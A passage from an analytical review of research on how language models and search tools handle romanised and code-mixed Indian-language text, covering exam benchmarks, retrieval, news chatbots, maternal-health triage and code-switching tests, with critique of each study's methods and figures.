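GPT-4o scored at least 86% in each of the three scripts but answered only 78% of the questions correctly in all three. It answered about 13% of the questions correctly in Gurmukhi but missed them in at least one other script. Some of those answers might have changed by chance, and Singh and colleagues report no repeat run in the same script that would show how often this happens. Their consistency score also depends heavily on accuracy. Kimi-VL got 48.5% right in Shahmukhi, so it could get at most 48.5% right in all three scripts, however consistent it was.

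The results for Qwen2-VL-72B need extra caution because Singh and colleagues left empty responses out of the accuracy figures. At least 47 of the model's 375 Gurmukhi answers seem to be missing, since no number of correct answers out of any total from 329 to 375 gives its exact score of 83.54%.

Singh and colleagues attribute nearly all the errors to comprehension because the models chose a wrong option instead of writing garbled text. But a model that understands a question and doesn't know the answer also chooses a wrong option. Singh and colleagues also suggest that models' knowledge may be tied to particular scripts. In one experiment, they put three solved examples before each question, in the same script as the question or a different one. Excluding Qwen2-VL-72B, the models' scores with different-script examples averaged 99% of their scores with same-script examples. One would expect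 a larger drop if models treated the scripts as unrelated, though the examples may have shown the models the task without supplying any of the facts they needed.

### Exam questions in romanised Malayalam

Romanising the input has sometimes helped. *RomanSetu* (Jaavid, Dabre and colleagues, 2024), cited by Saji and colleagues, found that it improved performance on multilingual tasks. One possible reason is that many models had learned mostly from English and split Indian scripts into long strings of bytes.

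A recent test in Malayalam, a language of southern India, mostly found losses in accuracy. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, 2026) tested versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano that had been further trained on different kinds of Malayalam text, with Google's Gemma 4 26B as a reference. The test used romanised versions of MILU, a set of multiple-choice questions from Indian examinations, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The translations in the table are machine translations from English.

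| Model and Malayalam training text | MILU, native | MILU, romanised | GSM8K, native | GSM8K, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, web text | 59.7 | 45.7 | 69.2 | 21.9 |
| Nemotron, web text and native-script translations | 64.0 | 47.0 | 78.5 | 30.1 |
| Nemotron, web text and romanised translations | not reported | 64.4 | not reported | 73.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.8 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 63.5 |

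The script gap on the exam questions was 14 points for the Nemotron model trained on web text and 17 for the one also trained on native-script translations. On the word problems, the gaps were 47 and 48 points respectively. The arithmetic was the same in both scripts, so these models evidently could not interpret much of the romanised text.

Gemma's results are harder to interpret, as it lost 7 points on the exam questions and none on the word problems. It may read romanised Malayalam well but recall facts less reliably when questions are romanised. The exam questions could also contain more names and rare words, which are harder to recognise in an unfamiliar spelling. The scoring rules for the word problems may also have differed between the two scripts, as the romanised version accepted only ordinary digits.

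Comparing the two Nemotron models trained without romanised translations gives a rough idea of whether facts learned in one script are available in the other. Adding native-script translations to the training raised the exam score by 4.4 points in native script but by only 1.3 in Latin letters. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat trained each version once, so the difference of about 3 points between these gains could be due to chance.

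The model trained on romanised translations scored 64.4% on the romanised exam questions, about the same as the best Nemotron score in native script, so the Latin spelling must have kept most of the information a model needs to answer. However, a program had romanised the training text. If the same program romanised the questions, the model had already seen their spelling conventions, which would be more regular than people's own spellings.

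Few tests directly measure how well models recall facts when questions are romanised. The Malayalam test covers only one language, and MILU and the Punjabi test are multiple-choice, so the correct answer is among the options. Even less is known about open questions, where the model has to produce the fact itself.

### How a search tool matches a question to a page

Chatbots also look facts up. Many search tools use an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The tool computes the vectors of its documents in advance. When a query arrives, it computes the query's vector and ranks the documents by *cosine similarity*:

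cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the query's vector, d is a document's vector, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. To get q · d, the tool multiplies each number in q by the number in the same position in d and adds the results. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show how a search can go wrong. Suppose the right page has the vector (0.96, 0.28), a wrong page has (0.28, 0.96), and an English query has (0.8, 0.6). The query's similarity is 0.94 to the right page and 0.80 to the wrong one. If the user mixes in words from another language and the query's vector becomes (0.6, 0.8), the two similarities swap and the tool ranks the wrong page first.

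In *Code-Switching Information Retrieval*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much mixed-language queries harm search. Three of the researchers rewrote English queries from four collections to mix English with Chinese or Japanese, and left the documents in English. For three of the collections, the team used *nDCG@10*, which scores the first ten results out of 100 and gives more credit for relevant documents in higher positions.

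On Touché 2020, a collection for finding arguments on debated issues, mixing English and Chinese in the queries lowered the score of e5-large-v2, an embedding model centred on English, from 42.5 to 22.9. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a larger multilingual model, fell from 75.8 to 68.6. BM25, a standard method that compares words instead of vectors, fell from 60.3 to 37.7. The losses were much smaller on a collection of programming problems, where Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored about 99 with both the original and the mixed queries. Touché has only 49 queries, so its exact figures are uncertain, but nearly all the embedding models scored lower with mixed queries on every collection measured with nDCG@10.

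Unfamiliar vocabulary is part of the problem. Zeng and colleagues added common Chinese words to the token list of e5-large-v2 and gave each one a starting vector averaged from its English translations. This recovered 8 of the 12 points the model had lost on average across the four collections. In Japanese, it recovered 5 of nearly 13. Recovering two-thirds of the loss in Chinese without retraining the rest of the model is a considerable gain, although Zeng and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap. Romanised Hindi or Arabic would be harder to handle this way, because a dictionary would need an entry for every common spelling.

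The fall was much larger on a second benchmark in the same study, for which a language model had rewritten the queries. The task was *reranking*, in which a model reorders a list of candidates, here questions from a forum about the Ubuntu operating system. With English-Japanese queries, e5-large-v2's score dropped from 60.17 to 25.75. Zeng and colleagues explain that reranking requires finer distinctions than other tasks.

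Mixed language may not be the only cause of the fall to 25.75. The model scored 26.20 with German and 26.38 with Spanish, although these languages share far more vocabulary with English than Japanese does. Two multilingual models also lost about 25 points on reranking with Japanese, but only 5 and 6 points on ordinary retrieval. A difference in how the researchers built or scored the two versions of the reranking task could produce such a uniform drop, so the fall is not a good estimate of how much mixed language usually lowers scores.

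Romanised queries were not a focus of the study, and its results do not apply directly to chatbots, which can write their own search queries instead of passing on the user's message. If a chatbot understands a romanised question, it can search in Devanagari or English and avoid the problem. If it misunderstands the question, it will search for the wrong thing, however good the search tool is.

### Six chatbots on the day's news

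For 14 days in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots with web search about that day's BBC News stories in six languages (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Each of the 2,100 questions had five options and was about a specific detail, such as a figure, a name or a place. The chatbots answered 79.3% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi. Without GPT-4o mini, the weakest chatbot, accuracy was about 84% in Hindi and between 92% and 95% in the other languages.

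The Hindi questions were in Devanagari, so romanisation did not cause this loss. Suzgun and colleagues attribute most of it to the evidence the chatbots found. Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors from all six languages by cause. In 38.8%, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it had relied on a source with different details. It had misread the right source in only 3.3%. The three models agreed completely on just over half the errors, so these shares are approximate.

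In one Hindi question, chatbots were asked what proportion of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but the chatbots answered 10% to 12%, based on English sources. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any other site, including every Hindi news outlet. An answer drawn from English sources may be defensible and count as wrong only because it differs from the BBC article, so the accuracy figure for Hindi partly measures whether a chatbot uses local reporting.

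Sorting the errors cannot fully separate misreading questions from failing to find answers, because a chatbot that misunderstands a question will search for the wrong thing, and the error may look like a failed search. In a more informative test, with search turned off, accuracy was near 60% in Hindi and between 51% and 61% in English, depending on the chatbot. The chatbots apparently understood the Hindi questions about as well as the English ones, but gained less from searching. This comparison is rough, because the questions differed between languages and a chatbot that guesses among five options is right 20% of the time.

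Other features of the test may have widened the gap. Suzgun and colleagues sent all the questions from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages more than it would in India. BBC Hindi also carries more local, transport and education stories, and chatbots are less accurate on these topics in every language. But Hindi accuracy was still lower on education questions alone.

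The scores also overstate how well the chatbots would answer ordinary questions. In a one-day trial across the six languages, accuracy fell from 86.9% when the chatbots chose from options to about 71% when they had to write their own answers. If options help this much with well-formed questions, the multiple-choice results for romanised Punjabi and Malayalam are probably too high.

Romanising the Hindi questions could lower accuracy further, because words in Latin letters do not match a Hindi article's Devanagari text unless the chatbot or its search tool converts them. It could also steer the search even more towards English pages. But it might help with some stories, since English-language Indian newspapers print the names of people and places in Latin letters. Suzgun and colleagues did not test romanised questions, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown.

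## Medical triage of romanised messages in India

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. A health service that receives more messages than its staff can read at once may use a language model to pick out the urgent ones, and treatment can be delayed if the model misreads a message. For example, overlooking the pregnancy in the constructed message about swollen feet could cause harm, because swelling during pregnancy can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition with high blood pressure.

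Khullar and colleagues tested this kind of decision in *Script Gap*, which they first published in December 2025 and later revised. Their 3,153 WhatsApp messages about pregnancy and newborn care are in seven languages: English, Hindi, Kannada, Telugu, Punjabi, Marathi and Nepali. Eight language models had to give each message one of three labels:

- *Emergency*, if the message could plausibly describe a symptom that needs immediate attention, such as bleeding, a high fever or a baby who has stopped feeding.
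- *Non-emergency*, if it clearly doesn't, as with questions about diet, teething or vaccination dates.
- *Insufficient information*, if it is too vague to decide.

The prompt listed emergency symptoms. It instructed the models to choose "emergency" if unsure between that and "insufficient information", and to explain each label in one or two English sentences. The people who set the correct labels used the same definitions.

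### The gap in each language

The table shows average F1 scores for the five models that did best overall: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. The last column shows how much the gap varied from model to model.

| Language | Native script | Romanised | Average gap | Smallest and largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 80.4 | 76.6 | 3.8 | 2.5 to 5.1 |
| Punjabi | 82.5 | 70.9 | 11.6 | 4.1 to 16.0 |
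| Telugu | 79.6 | 65.5 | 14.1 | 8.3 to 23.9 |
| Nepali | 75.7 | 61.4 | 14.3 | 9.5 to 19.4 |
| Kannada | 79.8 | 63.0 | 16.8 | 6.7 to 26.4 |
| Marathi | 76.8 | 59.8 | 17.1 | 9.7 to 26.0 |

Every model scored lower on romanised messages than on native-script messages in every language. The five models averaged 79.6 on English messages, about the same as on native script, so Latin letters are not a problem in themselves. The gap between native-script and romanised scores is about 4 points in Hindi, 14 in Nepali and 17 in Marathi. All three languages use Devanagari, so the native script doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the models' training text contained far more romanised Hindi than romanised Marathi or Nepali.

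The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. Hindi accounts for 860 of the messages. The other 2,293 are split among English and five other languages in two scripts each, which averages about 200 per group. With groups of that size, a gap of 15 points has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way. Averaging over five models does little to reduce that margin, because they all labelled the same messages.

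The first version of the paper summarised the gap as 5 to 12 points, and *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) still cites that range. The abstract of the revised version gives a gap of up to 24 points. The lower range comes from pooling all the languages for each model, which gives a lot of weight to romanised Hindi, with its 702 messages and small gap. The higher figure is for a particularly bad combination of language and model. The pooled range understates the gap for romanised Marathi and Kannada, where the average is well above 12 points.

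*VakyArth* (2026), a test of whether models understand what people mean beyond their literal words, found a similar overall difference using the same multiple-choice questions in both scripts. Models answered 76.5% correctly in native script and 70.6% in Latin letters. The script made no difference to Command-A's score in Hindi, but in Tamil the model scored almost 18 points lower in Latin letters. In Malayalam, Qwen3-32B scored 23 points lower in Latin letters, while Command-A scored slightly higher. A model's gap is therefore hard to predict from its results in another language or from another model's results in the same language.

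### Separating the spelling from the writer

The women who wrote the romanised messages were mostly not the ones who wrote in native script, so differences in what they asked may explain part of the gap. In one of the paper's examples, a woman asked in Devanagari when children should be vaccinated, and Claude correctly labelled her question a non-emergency. In another, a different woman wrote *Tika kb lgega isko* ("When will this one get the vaccine?"), and Claude labelled it as insufficient information. The second message has abbreviated spellings, but it is also vaguer. It refers to a particular child without giving an age, so nobody could answer it without asking for more details.

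The parallel test based on HealthBench avoids this problem because each question has the same content in both scripts. Across the six South Asian languages, scores averaged 5.4 points lower in Latin letters. This is better evidence that romanised spelling itself reduces accuracy. It is weaker evidence of how much accuracy real patients lose, because GPT-4o wrote both versions and its romanised spelling is probably more regular than that of a woman typing on her phone. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, most HealthBench conversations are also synthetic, generated from types of situation that physicians had listed.

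English words inside a romanised message seem to help. The five models averaged an F1 score of 80.3 on romanised messages that mixed languages, almost always with English, and 70.4 on those that did not. Khullar and colleagues suggest that English words act as anchors for the rest of the sentence. In *2 teka kab lagega baby ko* ("When will baby get the second vaccine shot?"), for example, the model can start from the familiar word *baby*. But the comparison pools the languages. If Hindi speakers used more English than Marathi or Kannada speakers did, the mixed messages would score higher even if the English words didn't help, because models handle romanised Hindi better.

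### Which mistakes become more common

A *confusion table* gives the share of messages with each correct label that received each of the three possible labels. Unlike an F1 score, it shows whether a model overlooks emergencies or mislabels questions about diet. In native script, 83.4% of non-emergencies received the right label, compared with only 67.4% in Latin letters. The share of emergencies that received the right label hardly changed, at 66.8% in native script and 65.4% in Latin letters.

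The script also affected how models labelled the emergencies they missed. In Latin letters, models labelled fewer of them "non-emergency" and more of them "insufficient information", which is usually the less dangerous mistake for a patient. A service that receives the label "non-emergency" may send a woman with bleeding general advice and close the conversation, whereas "insufficient information" should lead to a follow-up question or a review by a nurse.

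Khullar and colleagues call the gap a "critical safety liability", but most of it comes from routine questions that models misclassify, which weakens that claim. These errors still make women wait longer for simple answers, and staff have to check more harmless messages, which could delay urgent ones. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) similarly notes that unnecessary escalation in HealthBench's emergency questions can burden the health system. But the table provides little evidence that romanised spelling causes models to overlook more emergencies.

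The models missed emergencies in both scripts, which is a more serious safety problem than the gap between scripts. Even in native script, they did not label about a third of emergencies as emergencies, although their instructions were to prefer that label when in doubt. Closing the gap would only slightly reduce the number of missed emergencies.

The first version of the paper did report an increase in missed emergencies. On average, the rate for the five best models rose from 6.5% in native script to 7.7% in Latin letters. If recall was around two-thirds, "missed" can't mean every emergency that received another label. The figures may include only emergencies labelled as non-emergencies, or be percentages of a different total. Either way, the increase is about 1 percentage point, and it could easily be due to the content of the messages, because the two groups came from different women.

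In the same version, errors with the label "insufficient information" follow the main pattern. Among messages that did contain enough information, models wrongly chose this label for 11% of the native-script ones, 14% of the English ones and 20% of the romanised ones.

### Failures to understand and failures to decide

A model can mislabel a message because it misread it, or because it read it correctly and then chose the wrong label. The probability of a correct label combines both steps:

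P(correct) = P(understood) × P(correct | understood) + P(misread) × P(correct | misread)

Romanised spelling may cause models to understand fewer messages, and it may also cause them to choose worse labels for messages they have understood. Converting the spelling or training on more romanised text should help with misreading, while clearer label definitions might be enough if the model already understands the message.

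The first version of the paper concluded, mainly from the short explanations the models gave for their labels, that the models understood the messages but failed to choose the right label. For example, GPT-4o described the message *8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye* as a general question about what to do or avoid at eight months, with no mention of symptoms. This reading is correct and fits the definition of a non-emergency, but GPT-4o chose "insufficient information" on the grounds that the message was too vague and lacked specific symptoms.

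The wording of the prompt may have contributed to this. It reserved "insufficient information" for "vague, incomplete, or poorly written messages" that might hint at symptoms, so a model could take *krna chaiye ky ni krna* as a reason to choose that label. Another rule applied the label to any message too vague to match to symptoms, but a question about diet or vaccination doesn't match any symptoms either, however clearly the woman writes it. The prompt also included a warning against penalising informal or ungrammatical messages, but only where a symptom match was still possible. Models mostly applied these rules sensibly to native-script questions, so the prompt alone does not explain the gap, but it may have led them to treat untidy spelling as missing information. A prompt without "poorly written" would be easy to test.

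The revised version attributes only part of the gap to failures to decide, whereas the earlier version attributed all of it. Khullar and colleagues used a language model to judge from the *reasoning traces*, the text that some models write before they answer, whether a model had understood each message. In Hindi, most failures were failures to decide, while in Kannada and Telugu models more often failed to understand the message. This fits the gaps in scores, which are about 4 points in Hindi, 17 in Kannada and 14 in Telugu.

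A model can understand a message and still fail to decide correctly how urgent it is. In one trace, a message in romanised Hindi described stomach pain and a fever three days after colon surgery. The model identified all of this, called the symptoms red flags and wrote that such complications require "immediate care". It then chose "conditionally emergent" instead of "emergent" because the message did not include the severity of the pain and fever. Nothing in the trace suggests that the spelling confused it.

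The gap between native-script and romanised messages was still 3.8 points when the judge decided that a model had interpreted both versions correctly. Taken at face value, this means romanised spelling makes models choose worse labels even when they interpret the message correctly. The 3.8 points would also account for a large part of the 5.4-point average gap in the parallel test, although the two figures may not cover the same mix of messages and models.

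How far to trust the 3.8 points depends on how well the judge recognised misreadings, for several reasons:

- A reasoning trace is a text that the model writes, and it doesn't necessarily reflect everything that led to the label. A model may settle on "insufficient information" partly because of the spelling and then write a sensible paraphrase.
- A trace can be mostly right and still omit the detail that matters. One that mentions pregnancy and swelling but not that the swelling was sudden would look like good comprehension.
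- The judge is itself a language model. If it misreads a romanised word the same way as the model it is judging, it will approve the mistake.

A modest number of such errors could produce the whole remaining gap. Suppose the judge wrongly approves 10% of the romanised traces, and models label those misread messages correctly 38 points less often than the ones they understood. The average then falls by 0.10 × 38 = 3.8 points, without any failure to decide. These numbers are invented, but not extreme. Ruling this out would require speakers of the languages to check a sample of the traces, preferably without seeing which label the model chose.

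Khullar and colleagues also looked for signs of comprehension in the models' explanations by counting how often they repeated at least three words from the message. For romanised messages, four of the five models did so more often when their label was right, but Qwen3 did so in 58% of its wrong answers and 44% of its right ones. For native-script messages, all five did so more often when they were wrong. These results are hard to conclude anything from, because an English explanation has few opportunities to repeat words in another script, and repeating a word doesn't show that a model understood it. Phrases such as "the language appears to be" are a little more informative. They occurred more often for romanised messages, and three models used words about language more often in their wrong answers, as one would expect if they sometimes had trouble reading the text.

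### Agreement and uncertainty

The five best models all gave the same label to only 52.2% of the romanised messages, compared with 60.4% of the native-script messages and 63.9% of the English ones. For 27.3% of the romanised messages, only two or three models gave the most common label, compared with 19.3% in native script. If a service uses a different model, a romanised message is therefore more likely than a native-script or English one to get a different label. Vaguer messages may again explain part of the difference, since models would disagree about them in any script.

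Khullar and colleagues also measured how well two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen2.5-14B, could predict each token of a message from the ones before it. At every position the model assigns a probability pᵢ to each possible next token, and the *entropy* of these probabilities measures how uncertain it is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An entropy of 1 bit corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens, and each additional bit doubles that number. For GPT-OSS-20B, average entropy rose from 3.6 bits in native script to 5.6 in Latin letters, equivalent to choosing between about 49 equally likely tokens instead of 12. For Qwen2.5-14B, it rose from 1.7 to 4.6 bits.

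They interpret this as uncertainty that arises before any reasoning about triage begins. The English results don't fit that interpretation well, because English messages had an entropy of 4.9 bits for GPT-OSS-20B and 3.7 for Qwen2.5-14B, well above native script, yet the models they tested on triage did about as well in English as in native script. Entropy per token also depends on how the tokeniser splits the text. When it splits an Indian-script word into many small pieces, most of them are easy to predict because the first ones largely determine the rest. The same word in Latin letters may need fewer tokens, each harder to predict. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* mentions a similar comparison for Sinhala, also measured per token. To compare scripts fairly, researchers could compare the total entropy of all the tokens in each version of the same message.

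### Converting the messages first

Khullar and colleagues tried two ways of normalising the messages before triage. GPT-4o either translated them into English or, if they were romanised, converted them into native script. GPT-4o and Llama 4 then labelled the normalised messages. The table shows F1 scores for all the languages combined.

| Original script | Form the model labelled | GPT-4o | Llama 4 |
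|---|---|---|---|
| Native | Unchanged | 81.3 | 77.6 |
| Native | English | 81.4 | 78.1 |
| Romanised | Unchanged | 75.3 | 73.0 |
| Romanised | English | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| Romanised | Native script | 80.1 | 76.4 |

Converting the messages to native script raised GPT-4o's score by 4.8 points, closing 80% of its 6-point gap. It also closed 3.4 points of Llama 4's 4.6-point gap. Translating the messages into English helped Llama 4 almost as much but raised GPT-4o's score by only 2.2 points, perhaps because translation changes the wording more than script conversion does.

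This is the study's strongest evidence that the form of the messages causes most of the pooled gap. Conversion did not change the women, their questions or the correct labels, so none of these can explain the improvement. By contrast, the rule-based conversion of romanised Bangla, which could not use context, did not help.

Some of the improvement may come from fuller, more consistent spelling rather than the change of script. When GPT-4o converts *krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye* to Devanagari, it also has to write out the missing vowels and choose one spelling for each word. Khullar and colleagues did not test a romanised version with full, consistent spelling, which would have shown how much this contributes.

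GPT-4o labels romanised messages more accurately when it works from its own conversions of them. It must have interpreted most of the messages correctly to convert them so well. It may interpret them more accurately when that is its only task. Or it may always interpret them correctly but mislabel some because of the messy spelling, which would support the idea that the model fails at choosing the label.

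### A second pass for uncertain messages

A higher F1 score does not guarantee that a service is safer. When Khullar and colleagues normalised every message, GPT-4o's recall for emergencies fell. An invented example shows how a score can rise while recall falls. Of 100 messages, 10 are emergencies. Before normalisation, a model labels 7 of the emergencies and 68 of the other 90 messages correctly. After normalisation, it labels 6 emergencies and 76 of the others correctly. Accuracy rises from 75% to 82%, but the model misses one more woman who needs urgent care.

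The fall might come from the instruction to choose "emergency" when in doubt. If GPT-4o is less uncertain about tidier text, it will apply that instruction less often and miss some emergencies. Conversion could also remove or soften a detail, for example by replacing an unclear word for bleeding with a harmless one. The scores fit both explanations, which call for different precautions.

The revised paper proposes a method called *Uncertainty-based Selective Routing*, which normalises only some of the messages. The model first labels each message as the woman wrote it. The service keeps that label if the model seems certain. Otherwise, the service normalises the message and has the model label it again.

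A model may be uncertain about a message if it labels the message differently at different sampling temperatures. Khullar and colleagues tested for such changes and also measured disagreement between models. If a model labels a message an emergency at one temperature and a non-emergency at another, the service has good reason to review it.

Routing also takes fewer steps. If a model is uncertain about 30 of 100 messages, the service needs 100 first labels, 30 conversions and 30 second labels, or 160 steps. Converting and labelling all 100 messages takes 200. More importantly, emergencies that the model recognises with confidence are not converted, so conversion cannot make them lose their emergency label.

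But the method can only correct mistakes that the model is uncertain about. A model that confidently reads *pet se hu* as a stomach complaint will give the same wrong label at every temperature, and the message will never reach the second pass. When the model is uncertain about a real emergency, the message can also lose its emergency label after conversion, just as it can when a service normalises every message. A service could prevent this by keeping the emergency label if either pass produces it, but this would cause more false alarms.

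### Nearly two million errors

The best-known figure from the study is its estimate that the script gap could cause "nearly 2 million" additional triage errors at the partner organisation. The calculation multiplies the number of patients the organisation reaches by the romanised share of the messages and the average gap:

41,000,000 × 0.56 × 0.085 ≈ 1,950,000

The arithmetic is correct, but each of the three numbers stands for something slightly different from what the calculation needs.

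The figure of 41 million counts people. Using it as a count of messages assumes that every patient writes exactly once and that a language model triages each message. Many patients may never write, and others may write every week.

The 56% is the romanised share of a *stratified sample*, in which researchers choose how many messages to take from each group. Such a sample is useful for comparing languages, but the romanised share among all users could be higher or lower. More than four-fifths of the Hindi messages in the sample are romanised, so a service with mostly Hindi-speaking users would probably have a share well above 56%. The accuracy gap would also be smaller there, because models lose much less accuracy in romanised Hindi than in the other languages.

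The 8.5% is a difference in F1 points, not the share of messages that change from a right label to a wrong one, and it compares different groups of women. The same calculation with the 5.4 points from the parallel test gives about 1.24 million, but that test used machine-written messages. All of these gaps were measured with models from 2024 and 2025, and a service that uses newer models may have a different gap.

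The confusion table gives a better idea of what the errors would be. Suppose that 23 million people each send one romanised message and that 10% of these, a figure assumed for illustration, are emergencies. A 16-point fall on the 20.7 million non-emergencies would add 3.3 million errors, more than the paper's estimate. A 1.4-point fall on the 2.3 million emergencies would add about 32,000, which is still a lot of women, if a difference this small is real. But even in native script, where recall is 66.8%, models would miss about 760,000 of the same emergencies. "Nearly 2 million" is therefore a rough guess at the number of wrong labels, nearly all of them on routine questions.

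### Four thousand questions in Hinglish

A larger collection of Indian health questions shows mistakes that changing the script would probably not fix. *Understanding User Intent in Code-Mixed Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (Dey et al., 2026) uses 4,161 questions from a trial chatbot that the Myna Mahila Foundation, a women's health charity, ran with 488 women in informal settlements of Mumbai. About 62% of the questions are in romanised Hindi, often with English loanwords such as *periods*, and 38% mix the two languages more thoroughly. Some English words are hard to recognise, such as *det* ("date") and *piryat* ("period") in *Det ke pahele piryat q aata hai* ("Why do periods come before the date?").

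Fifteen models had to assign each question to one of 8 topics, such as menstrual health or contraception, and then to one of 40 subtopics. The main score, the *hierarchical F1*, gives half credit for the right topic with the wrong subtopic. Because every question has one topic and one subtopic, it is simply the average of two shares:

hierarchical F1 = (share with the right topic + share with both right) / 2

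GPT-5 did best, with the right topic for 88.6% of the questions and both labels right for 68.3%, which gives a score of 0.784. GPT-4o scored 0.779, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the newer model was not clearly better. Sarvam-M, an open model trained for Indian languages, scored 0.757, slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.745. But training for Indian languages did not guarantee a high score, since Airavata, a smaller Hindi model, scored only 0.404.

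Some of the mistakes would give a woman the opposite of the advice she needs. One woman wrote that she and her partner had been trying for a year, without success, *bacha rukhne ke liye*, "to have a child". *Bacha rukna* literally means that a child "stops" or "stays", but here it means conceiving. Of the six models Dey and colleagues compared, GPT-5 and Claude interpreted the message correctly, while the other four took it for a question about preventing pregnancy. *Safaiya kaise karwate hain?* is a question about how an abortion is done, and its word for abortion literally means "cleaning". Again only GPT-5 and Claude chose the right category, and other models suggested hygiene or sanitary products. All six misclassified a question about "test tube" treatment, meaning IVF, mostly as family planning or sterilisation.

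A model can understand a question and still label it wrongly. The models received the names of the categories but not the definitions the two annotators used. When a woman asked what to do about vomiting in the fifth month of pregnancy, three of the six models chose "pregnancy information" instead of "antepartum", the period before birth, but they may have understood her question. Dey and colleagues accept that a question about whether Muslims approve of family planning could belong under religion or under contraception. The share of questions that GPT-5 misunderstood is therefore probably well below the 32% that it labelled wrongly.

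The study can't show how much romanised spelling reduces accuracy, because it didn't test the models on the same questions in Devanagari. It does show a limit of converting the script. Even if a program correctly converts *bacha rukna* to बच्चा रुकना, a model can still misinterpret the expression and give contraception advice to a woman who wants a child.

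## Mixing two languages in one message

In the Indian maternal health service, models labelled romanised messages more accurately when the messages contained English words. But different women wrote the messages with and without English, so other differences in their writing may explain the result. Parallel tests avoid this problem by giving models the same question in one language and in a mixed version. The way researchers mix the languages affects how natural the question sounds and how much accuracy models lose.

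### Five versions of one sentence

The invented sentence "My mother takes the tablets but her fever is not going down" could be written in romanised Hindi as *meri maa goliyan leti hain lekin unka bukhar kam nahi ho raha*. The table shows five ways to mix the two languages.

| Method | Result | Would a bilingual person write it? |
|---|---|---|
| English nouns in the Hindi sentence | *meri* mother tablets *leti hain lekin unka* fever *kam nahi ho raha* | Yes |
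| Hindi nouns in the English sentence | My *maa* takes the *goliyan* but her *bukhar* is not going down | Possibly, but it sounds odd |
| A switch at a point that both grammars allow | My mother takes the tablets *lekin unka bukhar kam nahi ho raha* | Yes |
| Random words | *Meri* mother *leti* the tablets but her fever *hai* not going *neeche* | No |
| Human writing | *mummy* tablet *le rhi h* but fever *kam ni ho rha* | Yes |

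The third version follows what linguists call the *equivalence constraint*, the rule that people switch languages where the word order of both matches. Hindi and English both put the word for "but" between the two clauses, so switching there disrupts neither language's word order. The random version breaks the rule several times. Its word-by-word translation also damages the meaning, because *neeche* means "down" in the sense of a lower place. The human version has shortened spellings that programs rarely produce.

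*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* reports how natural native speakers found mixed-language questions written by GPT-5.2. The model mixed English questions with other languages under four kinds of instruction, and the speakers scored samples from 1 to 5. Questions with the other language's grammar averaged 3.88, those for which the model only had to sound natural 3.68, those with random switches 3.53, and those with English grammar 2.99. The gap between the two grammars varied a lot by language. French speakers gave English grammar 1.09 and French grammar 3.22, while romanised Hindi scored 3.89 with English grammar and 4.54 with Hindi grammar. A Hindi speaker may therefore find the second version in the table unusual but acceptable.

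These methods all produce text, but CS3-Bench tests speech models on spoken questions that mix Mandarin and English, so errors can also come from misrecognised words.

### Foreign nouns in English questions

Mohamed and colleagues put Arabic, German, French and Chinese nouns into English questions, as in the second version above. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the nouns in each sentence with gaps, then filled the gaps with words from a translation. The questions came from three tests: Belebele, on understanding short passages; MMLU, on knowledge of many subjects; and XNLI, on whether one sentence follows from another. The team gave the questions to eight open models: three sizes each of Llama and Qwen 2.5, the French-developed Mistral 7B, and ALLaM 7B, which specialises in Arabic.

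All eight models lost accuracy with every language. The average loss was 6.9 percentage points with Arabic nouns, 5.6 with German, 5.0 with French and 4.9 with Chinese. Mohamed and colleagues had expected larger losses for languages more distant from English, but Chinese, which is unrelated to English, reduced accuracy less than German, which is closely related.

How well a model knows the inserted language seems to be a better guide. ALLaM lost only 3 points with Arabic nouns and 5 or 6 with the others. Qwen 7B, from a family that is strong in Chinese, lost 4 points with Chinese nouns and 9 with Arabic. (These figures come from the paper's table of scores. Its text gives ALLaM's loss in Arabic as 6 points.)

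Two other results were unexpected. When the team replaced a random 20% of the words instead of the nouns, the average loss was 5.0 points, slightly below the 5.6 for nouns, although they had predicted that breaking the grammar would do more harm. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grammar, because random replacement also affects words such as "the", which a reader can do without. Adding more languages made little difference. On MMLU, mixing in nouns from all four languages lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points, compared with 5.5 for French and German together and 5.8 for Arabic and Chinese.

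The size of the loss also depends on the prompt. Telling Qwen 72B in the prompt that the text was mixed raised its accuracy from about 65% to between 70% and 72%, above its 69% on plain English. The same instruction lowered Llama 70B's accuracy on text with Chinese nouns from 67% to 50%. The English questions had no extra instruction, so Qwen's higher score does not show that it handles mixed text better than English. An instruction can change a score by 17 points or more, which is enough to hide or exaggerate a 5-point loss from mixing languages.

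### English nouns in other languages

Many people do the opposite and put English words into their own language. Mohamed and colleagues also tested this and got quite different results. The table shows average accuracy for the eight models, calculated from their published scores.

| Other language | That language alone | That language with English nouns | English with that language's nouns | English alone |
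|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 46.5 | 52.6 | 53.6 | 60.5 |
| German | 51.1 | 53.1 | 54.9 | 60.5 |
| French | 54.5 | 56.3 | 55.5 | 60.5 |
| Chinese | 51.9 | 54.9 | 55.6 | 60.5 |

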